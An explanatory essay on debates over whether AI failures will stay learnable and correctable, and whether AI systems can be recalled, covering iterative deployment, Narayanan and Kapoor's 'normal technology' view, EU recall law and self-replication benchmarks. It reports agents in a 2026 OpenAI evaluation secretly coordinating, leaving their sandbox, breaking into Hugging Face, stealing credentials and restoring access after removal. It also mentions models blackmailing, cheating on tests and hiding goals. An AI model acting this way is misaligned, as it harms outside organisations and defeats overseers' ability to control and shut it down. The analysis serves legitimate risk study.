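Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focused on how the world could change before superintelligence arrives in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He was sympathetic to something like the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods in a world like today's would kill everyone. But the conclusion in the book's title follows only if superintelligence arrives in a world much like ours, or if the differences don't affect the outcome.

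Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky and Soares were relying on the second of these and had said almost nothing to defend it. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people may have had fairly powerful AI for years, and researchers may have far more experience with systems that cause noticeable harm by doing things nobody intended. He thinks this period will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most of the effort should go into using them.

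The philosopher Will MacAskill, who also reviewed the book in 2025, objected that it skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his view, people have to align or control a system slightly weaker than AGI, then use it to help them align AGI, then use both on something stronger, and so on, rather than align a superintelligence by themselves. Christiano had likewise expected AI to propose ideas and find flaws in them well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought people could use its proposals because, in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than having it.

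Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to MacAskill that this kind of help would achieve practically nothing in a race to build superintelligence. He expected a slightly superhuman AI asked to solve alignment to do one of four things:

- admit that it was stumped too
- refuse to help, or undermine the work, because helping was against its interests
- give a confident wrong answer
- lead the researchers visibly nowhere

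He argued that an AI too limited to notice that its goals differed from people's would probably also be too limited to do the research. But his list leaves out an AI that solves smaller problems whose answers people can check, and Christiano seems to have been counting mostly on that.

The harder objection is that there may be too little time to learn. MacAskill's best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the 2025 rate would take one year. If progress becomes four times as fast and AI speeds up safety research by the same factor, researchers will get as much done before each new generation of systems as they would have at the old pace. If safety research only doubles in speed, because people have to check the results, they will get half as much done. MacAskill also gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger acceleration, which would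 leave them time for even less.

Aaron Scher expressed this worry in a comment on Shlegeris's review. The book compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who worked without understanding the principles behind their work. Scher described Shlegeris's position as a plan to go from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years, with AI assistance. He thought this sounded very crazy at first and, after some reflection, only "moderately crazy". *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* rejects the comparison to alchemy because work on AI safety does not look like alchemy's consistent failures.

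Gradual progress is a forecast, and people who make this case have held it with varying confidence. Bensinger reports that in 2018 Christiano put the chance of a sudden jump in AI ability at 30 per cent. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would do well at mathematics, and he lost. One surprising result in mathematics is weak evidence about whether AI could gain the power to take over within weeks, but it suggests that progress can exceed the expectations of people who are counting on having time to learn.

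### Many Bobs

Boaz Barak argues that we can learn along the way from AI in use as well as in the laboratory. In MIRI's story, Bob is the mock dictator of a town. Barak replied that in reality there would be many generations of Bobs, and they would hold real jobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and others might become real mayors and then run a province. For the story to end as MIRI fears, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

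Barak thought that highly unlikely, though he admitted that people might explain away the smaller failures he expected along the way. In that case, he wrote, they would have "had many shots and missed them all". People would have failed to act on what they had seen, which would call for a different remedy from the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

A critic compared AI's first real opportunity to take over to a football team's first match, which differs from any training session. Barak replied, "There isn't one 'Game Day'", because AI systems are already in use and people keep giving them longer tasks and more independence. He argued that each new system would be a small step beyond those researchers had already studied. The critic suspected that the AIs he worried about would be too clever to give themselves away this way.

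Another commenter agreed with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study systems that really hide their intentions, but thought the work could easily go badly. Such systems would try to avoid detection and study. Capable models are expensive, so there might be only a few to examine, and what researchers learned from one might not apply to another. Researchers might also be in a great hurry if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

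Bensinger gave the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army still eventually becomes strong enough for a coup. But the ruler will get some warning if the general tends to reveal his intentions early. Barak expects AI systems to do this, but Bensinger doesn't.

### Learning by releasing AI in steps

OpenAI, where Barak works, has made this reasoning a policy called iterative deployment. The company releases successively stronger systems so that it can correct the faults of each before releasing the next. In February 2023 it said it wanted to learn from less powerful versions to minimize situations in which people get only one chance to get it right.

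In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In March 2025 it explained that it had once pictured AGI arriving in a single leap, which would make it sensible to practise extreme caution on weak systems. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It also expected that releasing systems in steps would give everyone else time to adapt.

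The policy allows a company to restrict access to some models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might limit riskier systems to trusted users or closely controlled settings, or release only the tools that an AI had developed. A restricted release reduces the harm a fault can do, but it leaves fewer people to find the fault. As systems become more dangerous, the company can therefore learn less from the open use that made the policy attractive.

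Millions of users are good at finding faults that appear in ordinary work, such as giving bad advice or being easy to trick. They can't find out what a system would do if it could defeat everyone, because no released system has been in that position. The policy also works only if the company corrects each system before releasing the next. Bensinger thought companies instead respond to each mishap with an easy patch and carry on until the next one surprises them.

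He recalled that people had spent years debating whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer, and that companies then rushed to connect their strongest systems to the internet. He asked people who expect AI to transform alignment research what clear sign would convince them it was not working, and how much time governments would then have to respond.

### How much learning is enough

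Bensinger also complained that critics misread his side as calling work on today's systems irrelevant to a superintelligence, when it only considers that work insufficient. The disagreement with Christiano is then more about whether people will learn enough before the critical try than about whether they can learn before it.

MacAskill answered that if the claim is only that the work is insufficient, it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure of it. That confidence would have to account for everything people might do with help from AGI-level systems and with any extra time they gained. One reader asked in response why anyone should be confident that the same work would be sufficient, given what is at stake.

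Both demands are reasonable, but they apply to different conclusions. Someone who predicts near-certain ruin has to show that the learning will fall short, while someone who opposes building a superintelligence only has to show that it might. Much of the criticism of the book targeted the prediction. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reviewer of the book wrote that she did not think gradual progress guaranteed safety. She would have agreed that there was an "Unacceptably High Chance" of everyone dying, but objected to the book's certainty. Shlegeris likewise thought companies were not on track to have good reason for confidence in powerful AI.

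MacAskill estimated the chance of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent. He described a wider camp, with estimates of up to about 40 per cent, that favours trying every measure that helps a little. Bensinger compared slower progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. This comparison assumes that both falls are deadly, which is what the two sides disagree about.

In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship, the most powerful rocket anyone had launched, blew up minutes into its first full test flight. Yudkowsky said that aligning an AGI would be like landing that rocket safely on the first attempt. Many readers replied that SpaceX hadn't needed to land it on the first attempt, because an uncrewed test flight was a cheap way to learn.

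One commenter accepted the comparison and asked how much more it would cost to succeed the first time if engineers could run other experiments but could not test a rocket of similar size. The commenter thought an extra 10 per cent would be manageable, and that twice the cost would be a problem but far from doom. Ten times the cost would create a hard political problem, because people would have to persuade everyone to go slowly enough to pay it. Another commenter thought that cutting the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take at least ten times the money and time, and that no budget could bring it to zero.

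These figures were guesses even for rockets, which engineers understand well. A comparison with rockets cannot show how closely today's AI resembles a system that could take over.

Barak asked whether any results from current AI would change his critics' expectations, and one critic named two that would. The first is that developers get models to almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, including never lying in their written reasoning and never deleting a user's code by mistake. The second is that researchers completely explain how the smallest version of GPT-2 works.

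## The case that AI failures will stay correctable, as with other technologies

Christiano and Carlsmith want people to prepare for a critical try, but other writers doubt that one is coming. They expect AI to go wrong often, and sometimes badly, but think people will keep repairing the damage and improving the next version, as they did with steam engines and the internet. Much of their reasoning goes back to Aaron Wildavsky, a Berkeley political scientist who was arguing about nuclear power.

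### Why Wildavsky thought mistakes make people safer

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days, Wildavsky was defending his recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) complained that opponents of nuclear power wanted a guarantee against error before they would allow a trial. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and builders learn from their faults to make later models safer, so banning the first model also prevents the safer second one.

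Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm, as when a government bans a drug until its maker proves it safe. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. An industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease adds to a society's resilience.

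Wildavsky thought most societies relied too much on anticipation. In a passage that appears in *Carrying the Fire*, he wrote that people cannot tell in advance which of many imagined dangers are real, and that whatever they spend on the wrong ones is not available when a real one arrives. He compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed thousands. Los Angeles was much richer than Managua but had not predicted its earthquake any better.

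Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", by which a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks, some of them fail and the others learn from the failures. He added that backup parts protect a system only if they don't fail together. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) examines the rule in a review of the book.

The rule depends on the failure staying within one part, so it doesn't justify attempting something that could destroy the whole system. This limit is especially important because a Cato Institute review described the book as mainly about improbable but catastrophic risks.

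Wildavsky limited his argument. In the 1979 letter, he wanted people to balance the two strategies by guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and coping with the rest as they came. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, published a year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" if it were so fragile that the slightest error could spread through it and cause a catastrophe. According to Short, Wildavsky's position in the 1988 book was to prefer anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it.

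These limits conflict when applied to AI. If a failure would be final, the 1978 article recommends anticipation. If nobody can predict the failure or knows how to prevent it, the 1988 book recommends resilience, but resilience cannot help if the failure leaves no survivors. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports trial and error with AI only if AI failures are survivable, which is disputed.

Wildavsky reasoned that society had become safer while introducing new hazards, so the new things must have done more good than harm. Short also objected that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered. Some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation.

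### What "normal technology" means

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a similar case about AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects, but over decades and under human control. They present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and exclude military AI from their analysis.

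"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and people adopting those products. Adoption is rarely fast, even when invention is. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

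Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help warn a doctor who already suspects it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed.

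Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness gives people time to find faults while a system still has a limited role. They also think careless companies often lose out in the market. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But they concede that social media went differently. People can usually trace a car crash to a faulty car, but nobody could establish the cause of the harms attributed to social media, as the learning test requires. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

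### Keeping power from following ability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that this need not lead to a loss of control, because an AI would also need power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. However capable a program is, it has less power than a bank clerk if it can draft transfers but not send them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who fear superintelligence expect power to follow ability, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining dangerous power. An organisation can give each system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs.

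They also see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people with AI to help them. This assumes that the AI helping them would not side with the AI it was meant to stop, as Carlsmith feared it might.

### What they hold about catastrophic misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They call it by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could establish whether it is.

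Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, they think an estimate of the risk of nuclear war mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation is unlikely to settle it.

A speculative risk can still be large, because researchers may find that the danger is real. The asteroid comparison is also too reassuring in one respect. The asteroid stayed the same while astronomers measured it, but companies keep building stronger AI while researchers study the risk.

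Their main reason for doubt is how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass these early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which they consider "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception.

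They want the main defences to be in the places a hostile AI would attack, such as computer networks and power grids, rather than relying only on the developers. The same defences would work against human attackers, so they would be worth having even if misaligned AI turned out to pose no risk.

### Resilience when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on these risks, so they look for policies that would help whichever side is right. These include early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that governments will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

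Some of their other proposals involve a trade-off. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, spread power more widely and give defenders good tools, but the two men acknowledge that promoting such models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

They defended this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their account of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products. They answered that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the material for a bomb is hard to obtain, whereas AI has no such bottleneck. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban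 would delay the dangers by only a few months unless governments kept making it stricter.

Precaution can also stop people from developing something useful. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it, and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that find security flaws automatically are another precedent. They have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have used them to fix their own systems.

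Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition may be difficult. They think AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, leaving schools and hospitals especially exposed. When the first internet worms spread, attackers briefly had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They also point out that slow adoption offers no protection against an attacker, who doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They were writing about human attackers, but the same would be true of an AI that attacked on its own. The delays that protect people's jobs would then give them little protection from a misaligned AI, and their safety would depend almost entirely on access controls and the strength of the defences.

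### Can anyone test the one-try story?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the job-automation company Mechanize, objected more bluntly that Yudkowsky and Soares had no testable theory. If a theory of how AI learns its goals makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can check it before superintelligence exists. They compared suspecting that a friendly AI is hiding hostile goals to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office means to poison everyone. Either suspicion could be true, they argued, but there is no reason to believe it without specific evidence.

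MIRI's supplement does offer evidence that AI develops "alien drives". Its examples include models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues replied that these faults are rare and recognisably human. But human faults can also be dangerous, since some people with human motives seize countries.

Like Barak, they saw no reason to expect a sharp line between weak AI and AI that could defeat everyone. They pointed out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't conquer the world. They expected AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct problems. They credited iterative deployment with making OpenAI's models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

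Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak systems to become more obedient. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides predict much the same behaviour from these systems. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have acceptable goals or hostile ones that it usually hides. They put the chance that it behaves well in a test at 99 per cent if its goals are acceptable and 95 per cent if they are hostile. Good behaviour in the test then lowers the probability of hostile goals only from 50 to 49 per cent, while bad behaviour raises it to 83 per cent.

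These figures are invented, but they show why good behaviour is weak evidence when both theories predict it. The charge of untestability therefore applies to both sides, because the same behaviour can't confirm that AI will stay safe once it is powerful. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but it is a poor basis for near-certainty. Bad behaviour would be more informative, but only if people agreed on what it showed, and they already disagree about the cases on MIRI's list.

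Each side has given some idea of what evidence it would accept.

| Who | What would change their view | Why it might not settle the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Evidence that current training methods give AI alien motives, or successful predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. | People can describe the same misbehaviour as human or alien. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI that clearly beats trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also propose watching how fast people adopt AI for important tasks. | AI could fall short on all of these and still be dangerous in other ways, such as breaking into computers. |
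| Barak's critic | Near-perfect behaviour on safety tasks, and a full explanation of the smallest GPT-2. | Both results would concern systems that could not take over. |

### How the position has held up in 2026

The prediction of slow economic change has held up fairly well. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their May essay, even Thompson agreed that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Rapid technical progress does not refute the prediction, because they had argued that adoption would be slow however fast the methods improved. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI would be slow to spread, and expects a profound jump in ability.

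Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are more disputed, and the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* describes them as already false or soon to be. However, the prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to experiments in which people merely changed an opinion or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since many people give to charity anyway. An AI that is very good at raising donations might still be unable to persuade a guard to open a vault.

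The agent incidents raise a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, and that a system must prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. No customer had put them to work there, and nobody had decided they had earned access to the company's computers. They gained that access because they were able to find a way in.

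The May essay appeared before that attack, but its argument can be extended to cover it. Companies could isolate agents better during tests, and their potential targets could improve their security. Both are ordinary engineering, and the incident did not leave the agents in permanent control of anything. Barnett and colleagues could add that they expect such incidents in the middle stage, when AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others. These answers are reasonable, but the position now requires access restrictions to work against systems that can look for ways around them, and to keep working as those systems improve.

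Correcting failures also requires people to hear about them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that gaps in the European Union's reporting rules could leave incidents like the July attack unreported. It cited two other incidents, from May and June, that became known only later. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on defences that governments have been slow to build. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had said of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". By May 2026 he and Kapoor were describing the American government's resilience efforts as underwhelming.

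### Recoverable so far

People have been able to recover from every AI failure so far, but none of those failures involved a system that could have defeated everyone. The claim that people will always be able to recover therefore needs further support. The 32 American nuclear accidents are some evidence that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion is limited, because many of them could in principle have caused one and none did. The many chatbot failures people have recovered from don't provide similar evidence about a system that could take over.

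The record shows that companies can find and correct many kinds of fault in systems they still control. Whether this continues depends on keeping AI from gaining too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to help with this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But they also describe handing AI larger tasks from start to finish as "an ever-present temptation", since human checks slow the work down. A company might be most likely to give in when a system has made no visible mistakes for years.

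"AI as Normal Technology" limits its forecast to a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people still control it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not know what comes afterwards, so they do not claim that AI failures will always be correctable. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have predicted computers.

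## Can an AI system be recalled once it is loose?

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI correctable by limiting what each system can reach. If those limits fail, someone has to recall the system, and how hard that is depends mostly on who holds the weights and who controls the computers. A model can act only while a computer is running its weights, so a developer that controls every copy can stop the model by switching off the machines, provided someone notices the problem in time.

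| Who holds the weights | Where the system acts | Example | What a recall takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | On the developer's or its partners' computers | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Refusing customers' requests |
| The developer | On other people's computers | The agents that broke into Hugging Face | Stopping the agents and removing what they left behind |
| Anyone who has downloaded or stolen them | On the holder's computers | An open-weight model | Finding and deleting every copy |
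| The AI system itself | On any computers it can obtain | Hypothetical for the strongest models | Removing copies faster than the system makes them |

### Switching off a service

Most people who use the strongest models never have a copy of them. They send a request over the internet, the model runs in a data centre, and the answer comes back. The developer can cut off access at any time by refusing the requests.

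On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, switched off Claude Fable 5, which it had launched that month, and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. That afternoon it had received an export control order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces to the US Department of Commerce. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government's letter cited national security but did not specify the concern.

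Anthropic chose to cut off every customer to be sure of complying with the order. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a complete shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to shut out only the people the order covered, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

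The suspension lasted 19 days. On 1 July Anthropic restored both models with new safeguards, first on its own platforms and then through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as it could.

This recall was fast and nearly complete because the models ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It was also an easy case, since the model did not resist and customers had used it for only a few days. If a hospital had run its records on the model for five years, switching it off would have been much more disruptive, as Collingridge would have predicted.

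Anthropic also could not take back what the model had already produced. A program that Fable 5 wrote for a customer on 11 June would still have run on 13 June, with any faults it contained.

### Agents that act on other people's computers

An agent is an AI model with tools that let it carry out a task by itself. Its weights can stay on the developer's machines while it changes things on someone else's, so the developer can stop the agent but may be unable to undo those changes.

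In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents in the attack seemed to be looking mainly for clues to how the test was scored.

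A technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the company had several chances to stop them sooner. On 26 May agents in training runs got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed similar activity at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced it to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

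On 4 July the agents used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it crashed. Staff found signs of a break-in, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the agents' message board. Staff restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

OpenAI had removed the agents' foothold without realising what they had been using it for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July break-in did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

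Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also collected passwords and keys and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack and had used its own AI to detect and analyse them.

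OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led it to look at its own agents. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face about some credentials the agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. That was 55 days after agents first got onto the internet and 23 days after the June alarm.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the researchers did not know why so many ended then. Other agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

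OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. But on 29 July, nine days after the response began, it found one more version still running on its own computers.

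Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off only the first model would have left those keys in place.

Some of the harm outside OpenAI was permanent. Hugging Face could replace a stolen password, but the agents had also copied some private data into public collections, where a stranger could have downloaded it. The damage could have been worse if anyone had tampered with the public models on Hugging Face's site, which many people download and run. Hugging Face reported no sign of this in its first announcement.

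The timeline in OpenAI's shorter account includes no theft of weights, so the company could still stop the agents by shutting down its own machines. That ability depends on how well it guards the weights. On 19 July the agents had gained full control of a cluster of research computers and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services.

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5, but that would not affect a package already on someone else's computer.

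The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident, in which an agent interacted with users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users. It cautioned that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions.

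### Copies that strangers hold

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The developer can later delete the download page and cancel the licence, and some companies will then stop using the model. But the developer has no list of everyone who holds a copy, and people may have renamed the file, altered it, backed it up or passed it on. A copy works as well as the original and can run on a computer that never connects to the internet.

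An open-weight model is also harder to fix than one offered as a service. Anthropic could add safeguards to Fable 5 once and apply them to every customer. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, contrast openly released AI models with nuclear technology. A country that helps another build a bomb has to move reactors, centrifuges, fuel or scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies watch for that. They argue that very little can prevent the spread of an openly released model. People can also remove a model's guardrails cheaply by training it a little further on dangerous material.

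Stolen weights start out in fewer hands. A thief who wants to keep an advantage may guard the file closely, and the police might seize it. But the developer may not know about the theft, and no one can prove that the thief made no other copy. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. These steps make a later theft harder but don't affect a copy someone has already taken and unlocked.

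Narayanan and Kapoor described a gap of a few months between closed and open models, which limits how long any recall can help. Suppose the gap is four months, and a closed model is found to have a dangerous ability two months after its launch. If the developer withdraws the model that day, about two months remain before anyone can download one of similar ability. A suspension as long as Fable 5's would use up almost a third of that time.

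After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable as the models involved. Locking away one family of weights therefore gave other companies some time to strengthen their security, but did not eliminate the capability.

The delay also lets a company about to publish weights see what went wrong with closed models of similar ability, and hold back if the faults look serious. This works only if the developers of the closed models report their failures honestly. The open model may also have faults of its own, since equally capable models can behave differently.

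Governments have a better chance of controlling the chips. Very large models need specialised processors that only a few countries can make, and Klyman and Piliero regard these processors as one part of AI that governments can control. A government that knew where the processors were could make it difficult for most holders of a large model to run many copies of it. The holders would still have the file, and might be able to run it later on cheaper or better processors.

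### What recall means in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses "recall" more loosely than engineers do. It defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A measure can therefore count as a recall even if some copies of the system survive.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also ask a provider to obey the Act's rules or, if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about risk across the Union, to reduce that risk.

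Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets this as a power to require such measures, and treats recall as one of the most extreme. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a formal discussion with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding. This procedure is slower than the American order of 12 June, which took effect the same day, and it gives the provider more chance to understand the concern and correct it.

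The Commission's power works best on a service, because the provider can stop answering requests. It would probably have been less useful against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was nothing on the market to withdraw. If a model's weights have been published, thousands of copies would keep working even if the provider did everything the Commission asked.

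All these measures work only if a provider exists and can obey. If an AI system ran on computers that its developer did not control, the Commission would have nobody to send the request to.

### A system that keeps its own copies running

To maintain itself, an AI system would have to obtain its own weights, copy them to another computer and run them there. It would also have to buy or steal computing power, and keep the copy running when someone tried to remove it.

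UK AISI's *RepliBench* divides the problem in a similar way. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a secure place, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them there for a long time. In one group of tasks, an agent has to create working copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers check whether a copy can do the same job.

The institute tested five leading models. *RepliBench* reports that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the tasks it requires and were improving rapidly. They could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model weights with only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies use and to set up copies that would reliably last.

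A model that succeeds at each task separately may still fail to complete them all in sequence. If it had a 70 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four about 24 per cent of the time. But a system that could try repeatedly would need only one complete success. With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

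The testers ran everything in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud and payment companies. A real company might notice an odd customer that a simulation would let through, but it might also have a weakness that the simulation lacked.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers simplified replication tasks, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes rapid improvement in models' ability to replicate. Simplified tasks measure how quickly models are improving better than they measure whether a model could survive on its own.

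The events of July 2026 are more recent evidence, though nobody designed them as a test of replication. OpenAI's agents obtained other people's credentials, ran programs on outside computers and set up ways to return after losing access. A self-maintaining system would need these three abilities, among others, and the agents used them against real companies. OpenAI's timeline does not show them moving a model's weights to another computer and running them there. That would have been much harder, because large models take up a great deal of storage and need several specialised processors working together.

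### Ten copies and a hundred removals a day

Suppose an AI system escapes and ten copies are running on day 0. The number of copies doubles every two days, or grows by about 41 per cent a day. Once defenders find out, they can remove 100 copies a day. Assume they can find every copy and that a removed copy stays removed.

The defenders face 160 copies if they start on day 8 and 320 if they start on day 10. On each day in the table, the copies multiply before the defenders remove 100.

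| Days after defenders start | Copies if they start on day 8 | Copies if they start on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 320 |
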